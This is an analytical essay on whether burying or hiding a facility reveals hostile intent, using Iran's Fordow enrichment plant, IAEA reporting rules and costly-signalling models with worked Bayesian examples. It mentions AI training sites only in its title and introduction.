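# When burying a facility is read as proof of hostile intent: nuclear plants, missile silos and AI training sites

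## Hardening, hiding and how rivals infer intent

Iran built the Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant, which enriches uranium, inside a mountain about 20 kilometres north of the city of Qom. It first told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN nuclear watchdog, about the plant in a letter of 21 September 2009, four days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it publicly. By Iran's own account, construction had begun two years earlier. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran said the plant would enrich uranium to at most 5 per cent, a level suited to reactor fuel, and was a backup in case someone bombed the main plant at Natanz. The three governments saw a small plant on a military base, unreported for years, and took it to be a place to make bomb material. A tunnel in a mountain is consistent with both explanations,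 so the question is whether burying the plant and keeping it secret gave anyone good reason to prefer one of them.

When a state buries missiles, command posts or factories, rival governments have to judge whether it has hostile intent. Since 2025, writers on AI policy have asked the same question about the sites where companies and states train advanced AI models.

### Hard, hidden, unreported

In early September 2009, Fordow was hard to destroy and secret, and Iran had not reported it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, even though it was required to. People who argue about the plant often conflate these three properties, though any of them can occur without the others.

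Hardening means building a site to survive attack, using deep rock, concrete or blast doors. Within weeks, Fordow was still hardened but mostly no longer hidden. IAEA inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October 2009, and Iran let them into every area. They photographed the piping, took environmental samples and found that the plant matched the design Iran had submitted. Regular checks followed. The agency now knew where the plant was and what Iran planned to install in it, but it still had questions about why Iran had begun the project, which physical inspection could not answer.

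Concealment means keeping a site's existence or purpose from others, whether or not the site is hardened. Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is a clear case of concealment without hardening. The US government kept its work secret from 1943, housed it in ordinary buildings above ground, and had no obligation to report it to an international body, because no such body existed. Concealment also comes in degrees. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but is still hiding it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors have never been allowed to enter the plant, and The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material.

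At Pickaxe Mountain, another Iranian site, satellite images show activity outside the tunnels but not inside them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used such images to track road paving and the hardening of entrances. But CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) could neither support nor refute an Israeli intelligence claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside.

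A facility is legally undeclared only if a state had a duty to report it and did not. Iran's duty comes from its safeguards agreement with the IAEA under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the dispute over Fordow was about which version of one clause, Code 3.1, applied. The old version let a state wait to report a new plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material. The revised version, which Iran accepted in 2003, requires design information as soon as the state decides to build. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was going back to the old version, but the IAEA's legal adviser later said that neither party could change the arrangement alone. This is why Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, could tell reporters that Iran had declared Fordow a year early, while the agency found that Iran had breached its obligations even if it decided to build when it said it did.

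The IAEA found the same breach at Darkhovin, where Iran planned a 360-megawatt power reactor. Iran had not hidden the project. The agency asked for the reactor's design in December 2007, but Iran did not send even preliminary information until September 2009. Construction would not start until 2011, so there was nothing yet to harden. A rival can infer very little from late paperwork for a reactor that inspectors already knew about, and certainly less than from late paperwork for an unannounced plant. Even from Fordow, the agency concluded only that it had less confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants. It did not conclude that Fordow had a weapons purpose.

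### Why an enrichment plant is ambiguous

The equipment in an enrichment plant mostly does not show the plant's purpose, so rivals have more need to infer it from tunnels. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form and draws off a stream slightly richer in uranium-235, which is lighter. One machine achieves little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade; at Natanz in 2009 each cascade had 164 centrifuges. Power reactors generally need uranium enriched to a few per cent. Bomb cores generally use uranium enriched to 90 per cent or more, as Crail explained in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. The same type of centrifuge can produce both if its operators feed the product through again or rearrange the piping.

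Going from 5 to 90 per cent enrichment also takes less work than the percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 140. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 130 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, so their figures differ, but reactor-grade uranium has still had most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent done on it.

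A state with a permitted enrichment programme could therefore try for a bomb by breakout, which means moving quickly from a permitted capability to a decisive one before others can stop it. In November 2009 Iran was running 3,936 centrifuges at Natanz under IAEA seals and cameras, and inspectors had made 31 unannounced visits since March 2007. A breakout there would have meant using those machines to enrich the existing fuel stock to weapons grade. The alternative is sneak-out, which means making the bomb material at a secret site. In September 2009 American officials reasoned that Iran probably wanted Fordow for this purpose, because monitoring at Natanz would easily catch an attempt to make weapons-grade uranium there.

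Depth gives a state more time to complete a breakout after it is detected, because bombing may not stop the centrifuges. A sneak-out depends on avoiding detection, so it needs concealment but not depth. By November 2009 Fordow was no longer useful as a secret plant, but its depth still offered protection. A state that wanted only reactor fuel and feared an air raid would have valued that protection too.

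### Costly signals

Economists have a standard model of what an observer can learn from someone who may have reason to mislead. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones when hiring. A poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good worker is worth 2. Anyone can buy education, which in this example has no effect on productivity. Counting both money and effort, *y* units of education cost a poor worker *y* and a good worker *y*/2.

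Suppose the employer pays 2 to anybody with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A good worker who gets the education keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. A poor worker would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't get the education. The employer's guess that educated workers are good turns out to be right, so the employer keeps making it. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

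Education here is a costly signal, an act that informs others because a sender with different aims or, as in this case, different abilities would not find it worthwhile. The types of worker separate, meaning that they act differently and so reveal which type they are. They can also pool, meaning that they act alike and reveal nothing. Suppose half the workers are less able, the threshold is only 0.4 units, and the employer pays educated workers the average value of 1.5 and everyone else 1. A less able worker now keeps 1.1 with the education and 1 without it, so everyone gets the education and the employer can't use a diploma to tell the types apart.

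Whether burial reveals a state's intent depends on how its benefits and drawbacks differ between states that want bombs and states that want fuel. Digging costs the same for both, so burial can distinguish them only if a bomb-seeker gains more from it, or if hiding a plant carries risks, such as sanctions if it is discovered, that a state with a lawful purpose would refuse to take. Spence also noted that when no applicant ever chooses a certain level of education, an employer may hold a mistaken belief about it that no evidence will correct. Hidden enrichment plants are rare enough that a government's beliefs about them may go untested for the same reason.

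The political scientist James Fearon adapted the idea to threats between states. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make themselves believed. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although that carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do sometimes bluff, which the model does not explain.

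A tunnel looks most like a sunk cost, but it also brings later costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added installment costs, which the sender is committed to paying in future, and reducible costs, which the sender pays now but can partly recover by following through. Quek's example of a mixed case is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. An underground plant is also mixed, because its owner has to ventilate and guard it for decades. In Quek's experiments, cheap sunk, tied-hands and installment signals were no more credible than free ones, and only expensive signals made a difference. That suggests observers will take notice of a facility built under a mountain, though they may not draw the right conclusion from it.

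A credible signal must also hurt a dishonest sender, though it need not hurt an honest one, as Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. States that want to look tough can often find such signals, but states that want to look peaceful usually cannot, because the gestures that would convince a rival also leave them exposed. Iran could have offered reassurance by building its backup plant on open ground, but that would have been too dangerous if it really expected air strikes. Since frightened states avoid such gestures, hostile states can avoid them too without standing out, so the absence of a reassuring gesture is only weak evidence of hostile intent.

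### Signals and indices

In Fearon's account, leaders accept losses so that others will believe them. A state that hides a plant hopes nobody will look, so it is odd to call the plant a message. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how governments perceive each other, had already supplied a better word, "index", in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote his definitions in a roundtable on his work that opens with Gavin's essay *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Jervis defines signals as statements or actions whose meaning rests on an understanding among the actors, as with a diplomatic note. Indices are statements or actions that observers treat as evidence in themselves, because observers believe they are "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions".

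Later writers have defined signals and indices differently. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, equated Jervis's signals with what scholars now call cheap talk and his indices with costly signals. He described indices as too costly or too integral to an actor to fake. Spence borrowed both words from Jervis but used "signal" for something a person can change, such as education, and "index" for something a person can't, such as age. Burial would be a signal on Spence's definition, since a state chooses to dig. But he added in a footnote that some things people could manipulate become indices in practice because the cost of manipulating them far exceeds the gain. His example is home ownership in the loan market. A tunnel under a mountain may also qualify, since hardly any state would dig one merely for the impression it makes.

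Burial is therefore an index in Jervis's sense, and only loosely a signal. The terms "separating" and "pooling" still apply, because they do not require the sender to intend to inform anybody. Spence's students may never think of themselves as signalling; they respond to the wages on offer, and the employer learns from what they do. The distinction between an index and a signal is less clear when a state knows that others are watching. Iran is unlikely to have expected commercial satellites to miss the new roads at Pickaxe Mountain, and it may intend some of what it builds there to be seen.

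The weak point in Jervis's definition is the word "believed". An index is only as good as the observer's theory of what it is linked to, and that theory can be wrong. Depth of rock is a good index of a capability, namely the capacity to survive bombing. It takes a further argument to make it an index of what the owner means to do with the machines that survive. Four views disagree about that argument:

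- Burial combined with secrecy reveals a weapons purpose, because a state that wanted only reactor fuel would not accept the expense and the risk of being caught.
- Burial reveals only that a state expects an attack, because a lawful plant under threat needs the same protection as an illicit one.
- The meaning depends on what lies under the rock, since protecting a missile that can retaliate may steady a rivalry while protecting an enrichment plant may help its owner finish a bomb.
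- Leaders seldom weigh such costs at all, and form their picture of a rival from vivid events.

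## The case that a buried and hidden plant reveals a weapons purpose

American officials first read burial as a sign of a weapons purpose at Natanz, seven years before they announced Fordow. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak behind front companies. According to Gerami and Goldschmidt's *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (2012), the United States had reportedly briefed the IAEA almost three months earlier. The exiles wrongly described Natanz as a fuel-production site. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) credits an analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington think tank, with first publicly calling it a centrifuge plant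 that December.

Satellite photographs from the same month showed large structures below ground level, some already under earth. The US State Department's *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program* said that Iran "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility" and had probably never meant to declare it. Boucher also argued that Iran had no commercial reason to build expensive fuel plants, because the gas it burned off as waste each year held more energy than its planned reactors would produce (quoted in the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran*, 2003). Iran's foreign minister replied that the country needed 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power within twenty years, and that nobody could conceal such sites.

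Iran then let inspectors into Natanz, and Western intelligence agencies assumed it would build a second plant somewhere else. In 2006 the CIA noticed an anti-aircraft battery arriving at a mountain near Qom, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. Leon Panetta, who became CIA director in 2009, told the magazine that the site "was built into a mountain; obviously that raised question marks". But the tunnel did not show what was inside, and some analysts thought it might be a decoy to draw attention from work elsewhere. Analysts searched satellite images for the narrow piping and vacuum equipment that centrifuges need. They became confident only in 2009, when Iran began installing equipment to receive the centrifuges, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran reveals it has a second uranium plant* reported.

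American officials planned to reveal the site early in any talks with Iran, but they came to believe that Iran had learned they knew about it. On 21 September Iran sent the IAEA its letter about a new pilot plant, without giving a location. Obama told Russia's president about the site on 23 September, and American, British and French intelligence officers briefed the IAEA in Vienna the next day. On 25 September, Obama, French president Nicolas Sarkozy and British prime minister Gordon Brown announced the site at a summit in Pittsburgh. The White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) contains their statements. Obama said that "the size and configuration of this facility is inconsistent with a peaceful program". Sarkozy linked Fordow to the exposure of Natanz, and Brown spoke of "serial deception".

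### Five steps from a tunnel to a bomb

A senior American official explained the reasoning to reporters later that morning, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). The official said that Iran could not make bomb material at Natanz unnoticed because the site was monitored, and that everyone would assume the worst if Iran expelled the inspectors. Iran's "obvious option", the official said, was another secret underground plant. American and allied agencies had spent several years looking for one, "and not surprisingly, we found one", the official said.

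Together with what other supporters of this view wrote at the time, the argument runs as follows:

1. Burying an enrichment plant is expensive and slow.
2. A state that wants only reactor fuel gains little from burying one.
3. Secrecy costs a fuel producer trade and trust, because other states cut off nuclear cooperation and impose sanctions when they find out.
4. The plant stood on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's military.
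5. A weapons purpose therefore explains the facts better than a fuel purpose does.

Gerami and Acton (2009), in *What Else Is Iran Hiding?*, called the evidence for a military programme compelling. They relied on the plant's location at a military base, its secrecy and its size. Iranian officials had said that fuelling one or two power stations would take 50,000 centrifuges, and Fordow had room for about 3,000. The size argument doesn't depend on the plant being buried or secret, so it could hold even if the other premises failed. The State Department's *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a cable telling American embassies what to say, added that only the most senior people in Iran's civilian atomic agency knew about the site.

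The fourth premise is the weakest. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, a set of prepared answers for officials, includes the intelligence agencies' judgment that the civilian agency was responsible for developing the plant and that the military did not run it. A tunnel on a military base was also not unusual in Iran. According to IPS's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit*, Paul Brannan, who analysed satellite images for ISIS, told the reporter Gareth Porter that the Iranian military had hundreds of them, and he thought this one had probably begun as an ordinary military tunnel.

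That possibility also weakens the first premise. The IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. If the early digging was for something else, Iran's atomic agency took over a tunnel that the state had already paid for. Putting centrifuges in it would have been fairly cheap, and the expense of the tunnel would be weak evidence of why Iran chose it for enrichment.

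The plant's secrecy is the strongest evidence of a weapons purpose, and the officials' reaction suggests they thought so too. They told reporters that the disclosure had set back Iran's weapons programme. The disclosure left the plant as deep as before, so they must have thought its secrecy made it useful for a bomb.

An example with invented numbers shows why secrecy is better evidence than burial. Suppose a government starts with even odds that a plant is for bombs or for fuel, and that 90 per cent of bomb-seekers would bury it, but so would 70 per cent of fuel producers who fear an air raid. Learning that the plant is buried then raises the probability of a bomb purpose from 50 per cent to only 56. If 90 per cent of bomb-seekers but only 30 per cent of fuel producers would hide the plant, learning that it is hidden raises the probability from 50 to 75 per cent. And if states that hide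 plants nearly always bury them, learning that a hidden plant is also buried adds almost nothing.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how many fuel producers would hide a plant. Brown's word "serial" is relevant because Iran had known since 2002 what happened when others discovered a secret enrichment plant, and a fuel producer that had been through this once should have been reluctant to risk it again. But Iran had been under Security Council sanctions since 2006 and had less trade and trust to lose than a state in good standing. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*, agreed that a covert plant makes sense for producing weapons-grade uranium, but noted that Iran might have kept Fordo secret to avoid being attacked.

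#### A bomb or the option of one

The intelligence agencies complicated the case when they stood by their 2007 estimate that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. Crail pointed out that the estimate had counted covert enrichment as part of such a program. Barzashka and Oelrich asked why the agencies had judged that the program had stopped if Washington already knew by then that Iran was building Fordow to make bomb material. They concluded that either the United States had not been sure what Iran was building, or construction had begun after the estimate.

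The official at the White House briefing made a more careful claim that is easier to defend. The official said that starting the plant in secret gave Iran "an option of producing weapons-grade uranium" without others knowing. Panetta had said much the same in May 2009, that Iran was at a minimum keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons. On this reading, Fordow is evidence that Iran wanted to be able to make a bomb unobserved, but not that it had decided to make one.

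Even if Iran wanted Fordow only as an option for building a bomb, the plant would have needed uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. Iran made it at Isfahan under IAEA inspection. Gerami and Acton reasoned that Iran would not risk diverting it from there, and so might have a second secret plant to produce it or an illicit supplier. Leonard Spector, a proliferation expert, suggested to the Los Angeles Times that Iran might have planned to feed Fordow with low-enriched uranium from Natanz, but inspectors were monitoring that material too. The case that Fordow was meant for a secret bomb therefore requires either another hidden source of uranium or the diversion of material under inspection. In 2009 this was both a reason to look for more sites and a gap in the case, since a secret enrichment plant would have been of little use without uranium to enrich.

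### What kind of signal burial would be

The first premise is that burial is expensive, and in Spence's model an expensive act can reveal what type of actor chose it. But the timing of the expense matters, and so does whether the actor can recover any of it. Quek sorts costly signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. This gives four mechanisms, and a buried plant fits three of them.

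| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | In a buried plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | Now | No | Excavation and concrete |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Ventilation, guards and upkeep |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, following through offsets part of the cost | Protection that makes an air raid cheaper to endure |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, backing down is costly | No close match |

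Tying hands fits this case badly because a leader who hides a plant has made no public promise to break. Sanctions do come later and depend on events, but somebody else's discovery of the plant triggers them, so a leader could face them without backing down from anything.

Reducible costs fit this case best. Quek's examples include bomb shelters and civil defence programmes, which a government pays for in advance and which lower the cost of a war if one comes. President Kennedy announced plans for fallout shelters during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and Quek treats this as a signal that the United States was prepared to fight. Carl Spaatz, a US Air Force chief of staff, thought Soviet shelters for civilians could be among "the most significant indicators" of Moscow's intentions. This reasoning is close to the argument about Fordow that a state preparing to survive an attack must be planning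 something that will provoke one.

Quek's experiments give some reason to think people find such preparations persuasive. Among 1,707 American adults recruited online in 2017, reducible costs were the only kind that made a threat more credible even when the costs were low. But the participants were judging whether an open threat was sincere, not trying to work out the purpose of something its owner had hidden. A shelter makes it believable that its owner could survive an attack, but a state that wanted to go on making reactor fuel after an air raid would pay for the same protection.

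Slantchev stresses in *Military Threats* that military moves such as mobilising troops cost money but also improve a side's chance of winning, unlike the useless education in Spence's example. He adds that preparations for war can look much the same from outside as moves meant only to influence an opponent. An enrichment plant is not a weapon, but burying the centrifuges under rock improves the owner's position in a similar way, because an enemy has less to gain from bombing them.

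Suppose a tunnel costs 10, and the protection is worth 15 to a state that wants a bomb and 4 to a state that wants fuel. Only the bomb-seeker digs, so the tunnel reveals a weapons purpose. If a neighbour then threatens air strikes, protection might become worth 12 to the fuel producer. Both states would dig, and the tunnel would reveal nothing, although it still costs 10. If the cost rose to 13, only the bomb-seeker would dig again. Digging reveals a weapons purpose only when the tunnel costs more than protection is worth to the fuel producer but less than it is worth to the bomb-seeker.

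So the first premise supports the conclusion only if the second is also true. Someone who says that Iran would never have gone to such expense for reactor fuel is assuming something about how much Iran feared for its fuel plants. Boucher's argument about natural gas does not support that assumption. It may show that enrichment was a bad investment for Iran, but a government that has decided to enrich anyway, perhaps for prestige or independence, still has to decide whether to protect the plant.

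### The duty to report

States often hide things from their rivals. The secrecy at Fordow looked worse because Iran had also hidden the plant from inspectors, when in the IAEA's view it was obliged to report it to them. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, set out the legal charge on the day of the announcement.

The charge rested on Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, which set out in detail how Iran must carry out the general duties in its 1974 safeguards agreement. The code originally required states to report a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. That left inspectors too little time to plan, so in the early 1990s the IAEA began requiring states to report a facility when they decided to build it. Iran was the last state with significant nuclear activities to accept the stricter rule, which it did in an exchange of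 letters in February 2003, after the exposure of Natanz.

Iran justified going back to the 180-day rule in March 2007 by saying that its parliament had never ratified the new version. Acton replied that parliament had not ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and that Iran regularly changed them without a vote, for example when it agreed to tighter monitoring as Natanz grew. The IAEA maintained that Iran could not change the rule on its own, and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said on 30 September that Iran was on the wrong side of the law.

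The safeguards agreement forbids a state to modify the arrangements alone, but Porter, defending Iran in the IPS article, argued that the law of treaties lets a state withdraw from a separable provision and that Iran had done so. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), written six months before the disclosure, is hard to reconcile with that argument, because the adviser had ruled out unilateral suspension as well as amendment. But the adviser also found it difficult to call a return to the 180-day rule a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agreement requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the IAEA had accepted that rule as good enough for some 22 years. Lawyers continued to dispute how binding the arrangements were. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) describes a reply to Acton by Dan Joyner, who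 thought that they might have no legal force at all.

The charge would be simpler if Iran had started the plant before March 2007, because even Iran agreed that the stricter rule applied until then. American officials said that it had, but would not give reporters a date. Iran's own accounts conflicted. Its letter to the IAEA put the start in the second half of 2007, but the head of its atomic agency told a news conference that the agency had taken over an old ammunition dump there in 2008. Barzashka and Oelrich found a local website that gave 2006. Satellite images could not settle the question because, as Barzashka and Oelrich pointed out, Iran could say that it had only been digging a hole and had decided later what to put in it. The White House official had conceded that a site like this "could have multiple uses" in the early stages of construction.

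Breaking the reporting rule is some evidence of a weapons purpose, but less than the speakers in Pittsburgh implied. Iran gave up the stricter rule openly, in a letter that alerted the inspectors that there might be plants they would not hear about. Giving such a warning would be unusual for a country starting a secret project. An American official disagreed, saying that the announcement "sets off some alarm bells" in anyone who already suspected concealment.

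A better test would be whether Iran would ever have reported Fordow of its own accord. Even under the 180-day rule, a fuel producer has to declare a plant before uranium arrives, while a state that wants to make bomb material in secret can never declare it. Iran wrote to the IAEA about two years before it planned to start the plant, well within the old deadline. If it wrote because it knew the secret was out, the letter is not evidence either way, since a state seeking a bomb would have written too in that position. If it did not know, the letter counts in its favour. Officials at the White House briefing said they believed that Iran had found out. In the government's prepared answers, the intelligence agencies replied "We do not know" when asked why Iran had revealed the plant when it did.

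## The case that burial shows only fear of attack

Iran said it had chosen a mountain for its second enrichment plant because it expected someone to bomb Natanz. In its letter of 21 September 2009, it claimed a right to protect sensitive nuclear sites by "passive defense", which means protection without shooting back, such as rock, concrete and dispersal. In a fuller account on 28 October, which the IAEA quoted in its November report, Iran wrote that it had prepared "contingency centers" for various organisations as threats of attack grew. It said that Natanz was one of the threatened targets, so its civilian atomic agency had asked Iran's Passive Defence Organization for one of these centers and received Fordow.

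Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed the atomic agency, had already told reporters that Iran picked the foot of a mountain "on purpose", for protection against air attack (Arab News, *Iran discloses location of nuclear site*). The Revolutionary Guards' compound next door already had air defences, and PBS (2009) quoted him as saying that any other site would have needed its own. If that is true, Iran chose the military location, which Gerami and Acton counted as evidence of a bomb programme, partly to save money.

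ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, seems to have found this believable. After the first inspection he told the New York Times that the findings were "nothing to be worried about" and called Fordow "a hole in a mountain", according to RFE/RL. His agency was more guarded in its formal report. It asked Iran for the original engineering drawings and access to the project manager and designers, to check Iran's account of the plant's purpose.

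Of two smaller details in the IAEA's report, one supports this case and the other weakens it. In August 2009, a month before the Fordow letter, Iran told the agency that it would put an analytical laboratory at its Isfahan uranium conversion plant in an underground storage area. Such a laboratory tests samples and enriches nothing, so the plan fits a general policy of protecting nuclear equipment from bombs. But Iran also said that Natanz would assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate its equipment. Because Fordow would have relied on Natanz for its machines, it would have had difficulty serving as a backup soon after a raid on Natanz.

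### Reasons to expect an attack

Iran faced a real danger of attack. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building above ground near Baghdad, although Iraq had placed it under IAEA safeguards. *The Iran Attack Plan* (Cordesman, 2009) recalls that in 2004 someone asked the deputy chief of staff of the Israeli army how far Israel would go to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The Wall Street Journal published the article on the day the three leaders announced Fordow.

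The United States had made threats too. Common Dreams (2009) describes reports in December 2006 that Washington was sending a second aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf as a message to Iran. In January 2007, President Bush accused Iran of supporting attacks in Iraq. Iran stopped applying the stricter reporting rule that March and, by its own account, took over the Fordow tunnel later that year.

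Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, rejected the whole explanation as "disingenuous" in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (2009). He pointed to satellite images of construction at Fordow in 2002. If Iran already meant Fordow to be a nuclear site before the exiles exposed Natanz that August, he argued, it can't have been reacting to threats against Natanz, because it had no reason to think anyone knew Natanz existed. Even according to the 2007 American intelligence estimate, Iran was working on weapons when it would have made that decision.

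Ford said "if" because the IAEA had not established when Iran decided to put centrifuges there. Early digging is consistent with Iran's letter, which describes Fordow as one of several shelters the state had already built when Iran's atomic agency asked for one. A government that remembered Osirak could also have wanted a protected plant before anyone threatened Natanz by name. The date of the design work is harder to reconcile with Iran's account. Several governments told the IAEA that this work began in 2006, a year before Iran said it had allocated the site, and perhaps before the American threats of that winter. That would make Iran's chronology false, but Iran could have misstated the dates and still have built the plant there because it feared an attack.

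### When both kinds of state dig

Whether or not Iran was honest, the fear explanation requires only that a state wanting nothing but reactor fuel would also have buried its plant in the same circumstances. A serious threat of air strikes could lead such a state to do so. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how serious the threat has to be.

Suppose a state buries a site whenever

*p* × *V* > *c*

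where *p* is the chance that someone attacks the site during its working life, *V* is how much the owner gains if the site survives, and *c* is the extra cost of burying it. Let *c* be 1 for everyone. A bomb-seeker values the site's survival at 20, because it has no other source of bomb material. A fuel producer values it at 5, because it could buy fuel abroad if it had to.

The bomb-seeker digs if the chance of attack, *p*, exceeds 0.05, and the fuel producer digs if it exceeds 0.2. If *p* is 0.1, only the bomb-seeker digs, so a rival can infer a weapons purpose from a tunnel. If *p* is 0.3, both dig, and the rival can't tell from a tunnel which type it faces. A rival therefore learns less from burial when the threat of attack is more credible.

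Because *p* covers the whole life of the plant, it can reach 0.2 even when the yearly risk is low. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 26 per cent over thirty years. A fuel producer could therefore think an attack unlikely in any given year and still conclude that the tunnel was worth building.

Governments that make threats partly control *p*, so each time they talk about bombing a rival's sites, they make it harder to infer the rival's aims from what it builds. The United States sent warships to the Gulf in the winter of 2006–07 and in 2009 cited a mountain plant as evidence of a weapons purpose. Sending the warships weakened that evidence, though it may have been good policy for other reasons.

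The thresholds also rise and fall with the cost of burial, *c*. Salehi was in effect claiming that *c* was low, because the tunnel and the air defences already existed. If *c* falls to 0.5, the fuel producer digs once the chance of attack passes 0.1 instead of 0.2.

The most questionable number is the value of 5 that the fuel producer places on its plant. Barzashka and Oelrich, in a 2010 article for Nuclear Engineering International, warned against judging Iran's programme as if a company ran it. On purely economic grounds, Iran would have done better to buy enrichment abroad, but it had paid extra for independence and staked a good deal of prestige on the result. It might therefore also pay for what they compared to insurance. A fuel producer that values its plant at 10 instead of 5 buries it at half the level of threat. If it values the plant as highly as a bomb-seeker does, the decision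 to bury doesn't distinguish the two at any level of threat.

*Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, reaches a related conclusion about military preparations in a crisis. It treats mobilising troops as a hedge, because the troops are useful if deterrence fails. The hedge is worth more to a state that is pessimistic about deterrence, dislikes risk, or would gain a lot of strength from mobilising. A state could be pessimistic about deterrence and dislike risk without planning to attack anyone.

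Barzashka and Oelrich added that a protected backup might lower the chance of attack, a possibility the model leaves out. If Iran could carry on enriching elsewhere, there would be less point in bombing Natanz. But outsiders threatened Natanz because they worried that it could make bomb material, so a backup would deter them only if it could do the same. Even a state with purely civil aims would then have a reason to build a protected plant with that capability. Barzashka and Oelrich doubted that Fordow was large enough to deter an attack on its own.

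The deterrence explanation is also hard to reconcile with the secrecy. A backup plant can discourage an attack only if the attacker knows about it, and Iran kept this one secret for at least two years. Iran's official explanation, that the plant would keep running after a raid, is consistent with that secrecy.

### How much a tunnel should change an observer's mind

Real observers don't know *p* or *V*, and states in similar positions will judge the danger differently. More realistically, observers can estimate what share of each type of state would bury a plant, then update by Bayes' rule.

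Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that a plant is for weapons. Suppose also that 90 per cent of bomb-seekers would bury their plants and that, in a quiet region, perhaps 10 per cent of fuel producers would. Out of 100 plants, 30 belong to bomb-seekers, who bury 27 of them, and 70 belong to fuel producers, who bury 7. Of the 34 buried plants, 27 are for weapons, so burial raises the probability to 27/34, or about 0.79.

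If the same states were in a region where people expect air raids, 60 per cent of fuel producers might bury their plants. That would be 42 plants, while the bomb-seekers would still bury 27, so the probability that a buried plant belongs to a bomb-seeker would be 27/69, or about 0.39. The probability changes only because the fuel producers behave differently.

| Share of fuel producers who bury | Probability of a weapons purpose if the plant is buried | If it stands in the open |
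|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the middle row, finding a tunnel raises the observer's probability that the state is seeking a bomb from 0.30 to 0.39, while finding an unprotected plant lowers it from 0.30 to 0.10 (last column). So when most states of both types would dig, an exposed plant can be more informative than a buried one. This assumes that nine in ten bomb-seekers bury their plants, which there are reasons to doubt.

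### The price of looking guilty

Suppose that rivals take burial as proof of guilt and punish any state that buries an enrichment plant, with sanctions or lost trade worth 1. If the chance of attack is 0.3, protection is worth 6 to the bomb-seeker and 1.5 to the fuel producer. Both would bury their plants if they only had to pay the digging cost of 1. The penalty raises the total cost to 2, so only the bomb-seeker still buries its plant, and burial is again evidence of intent.

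The rivals' suspicion produced the behavior that confirms it, much as the employer's belief about education does in Spence's model. If the rivals had treated tunnels as uninformative and punished nobody, both fuel producers and bomb-seekers would have dug, and that belief would have been correct too. So an outsider who sees that only bomb-seekers bury their plants can't conclude that fuel producers don't want to. The fuel producers may be accepting the risk of attack to avoid the punishment.

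The penalty must also rise with the chance of attack if it is to keep deterring the fuel producer. If that chance rises to 0.5, protection is worth 2.5 to the producer, which now digs despite the penalty. And if the punishment a state fears most is an air raid, suspicion makes a tunnel more attractive, because the tunnel protects against one.

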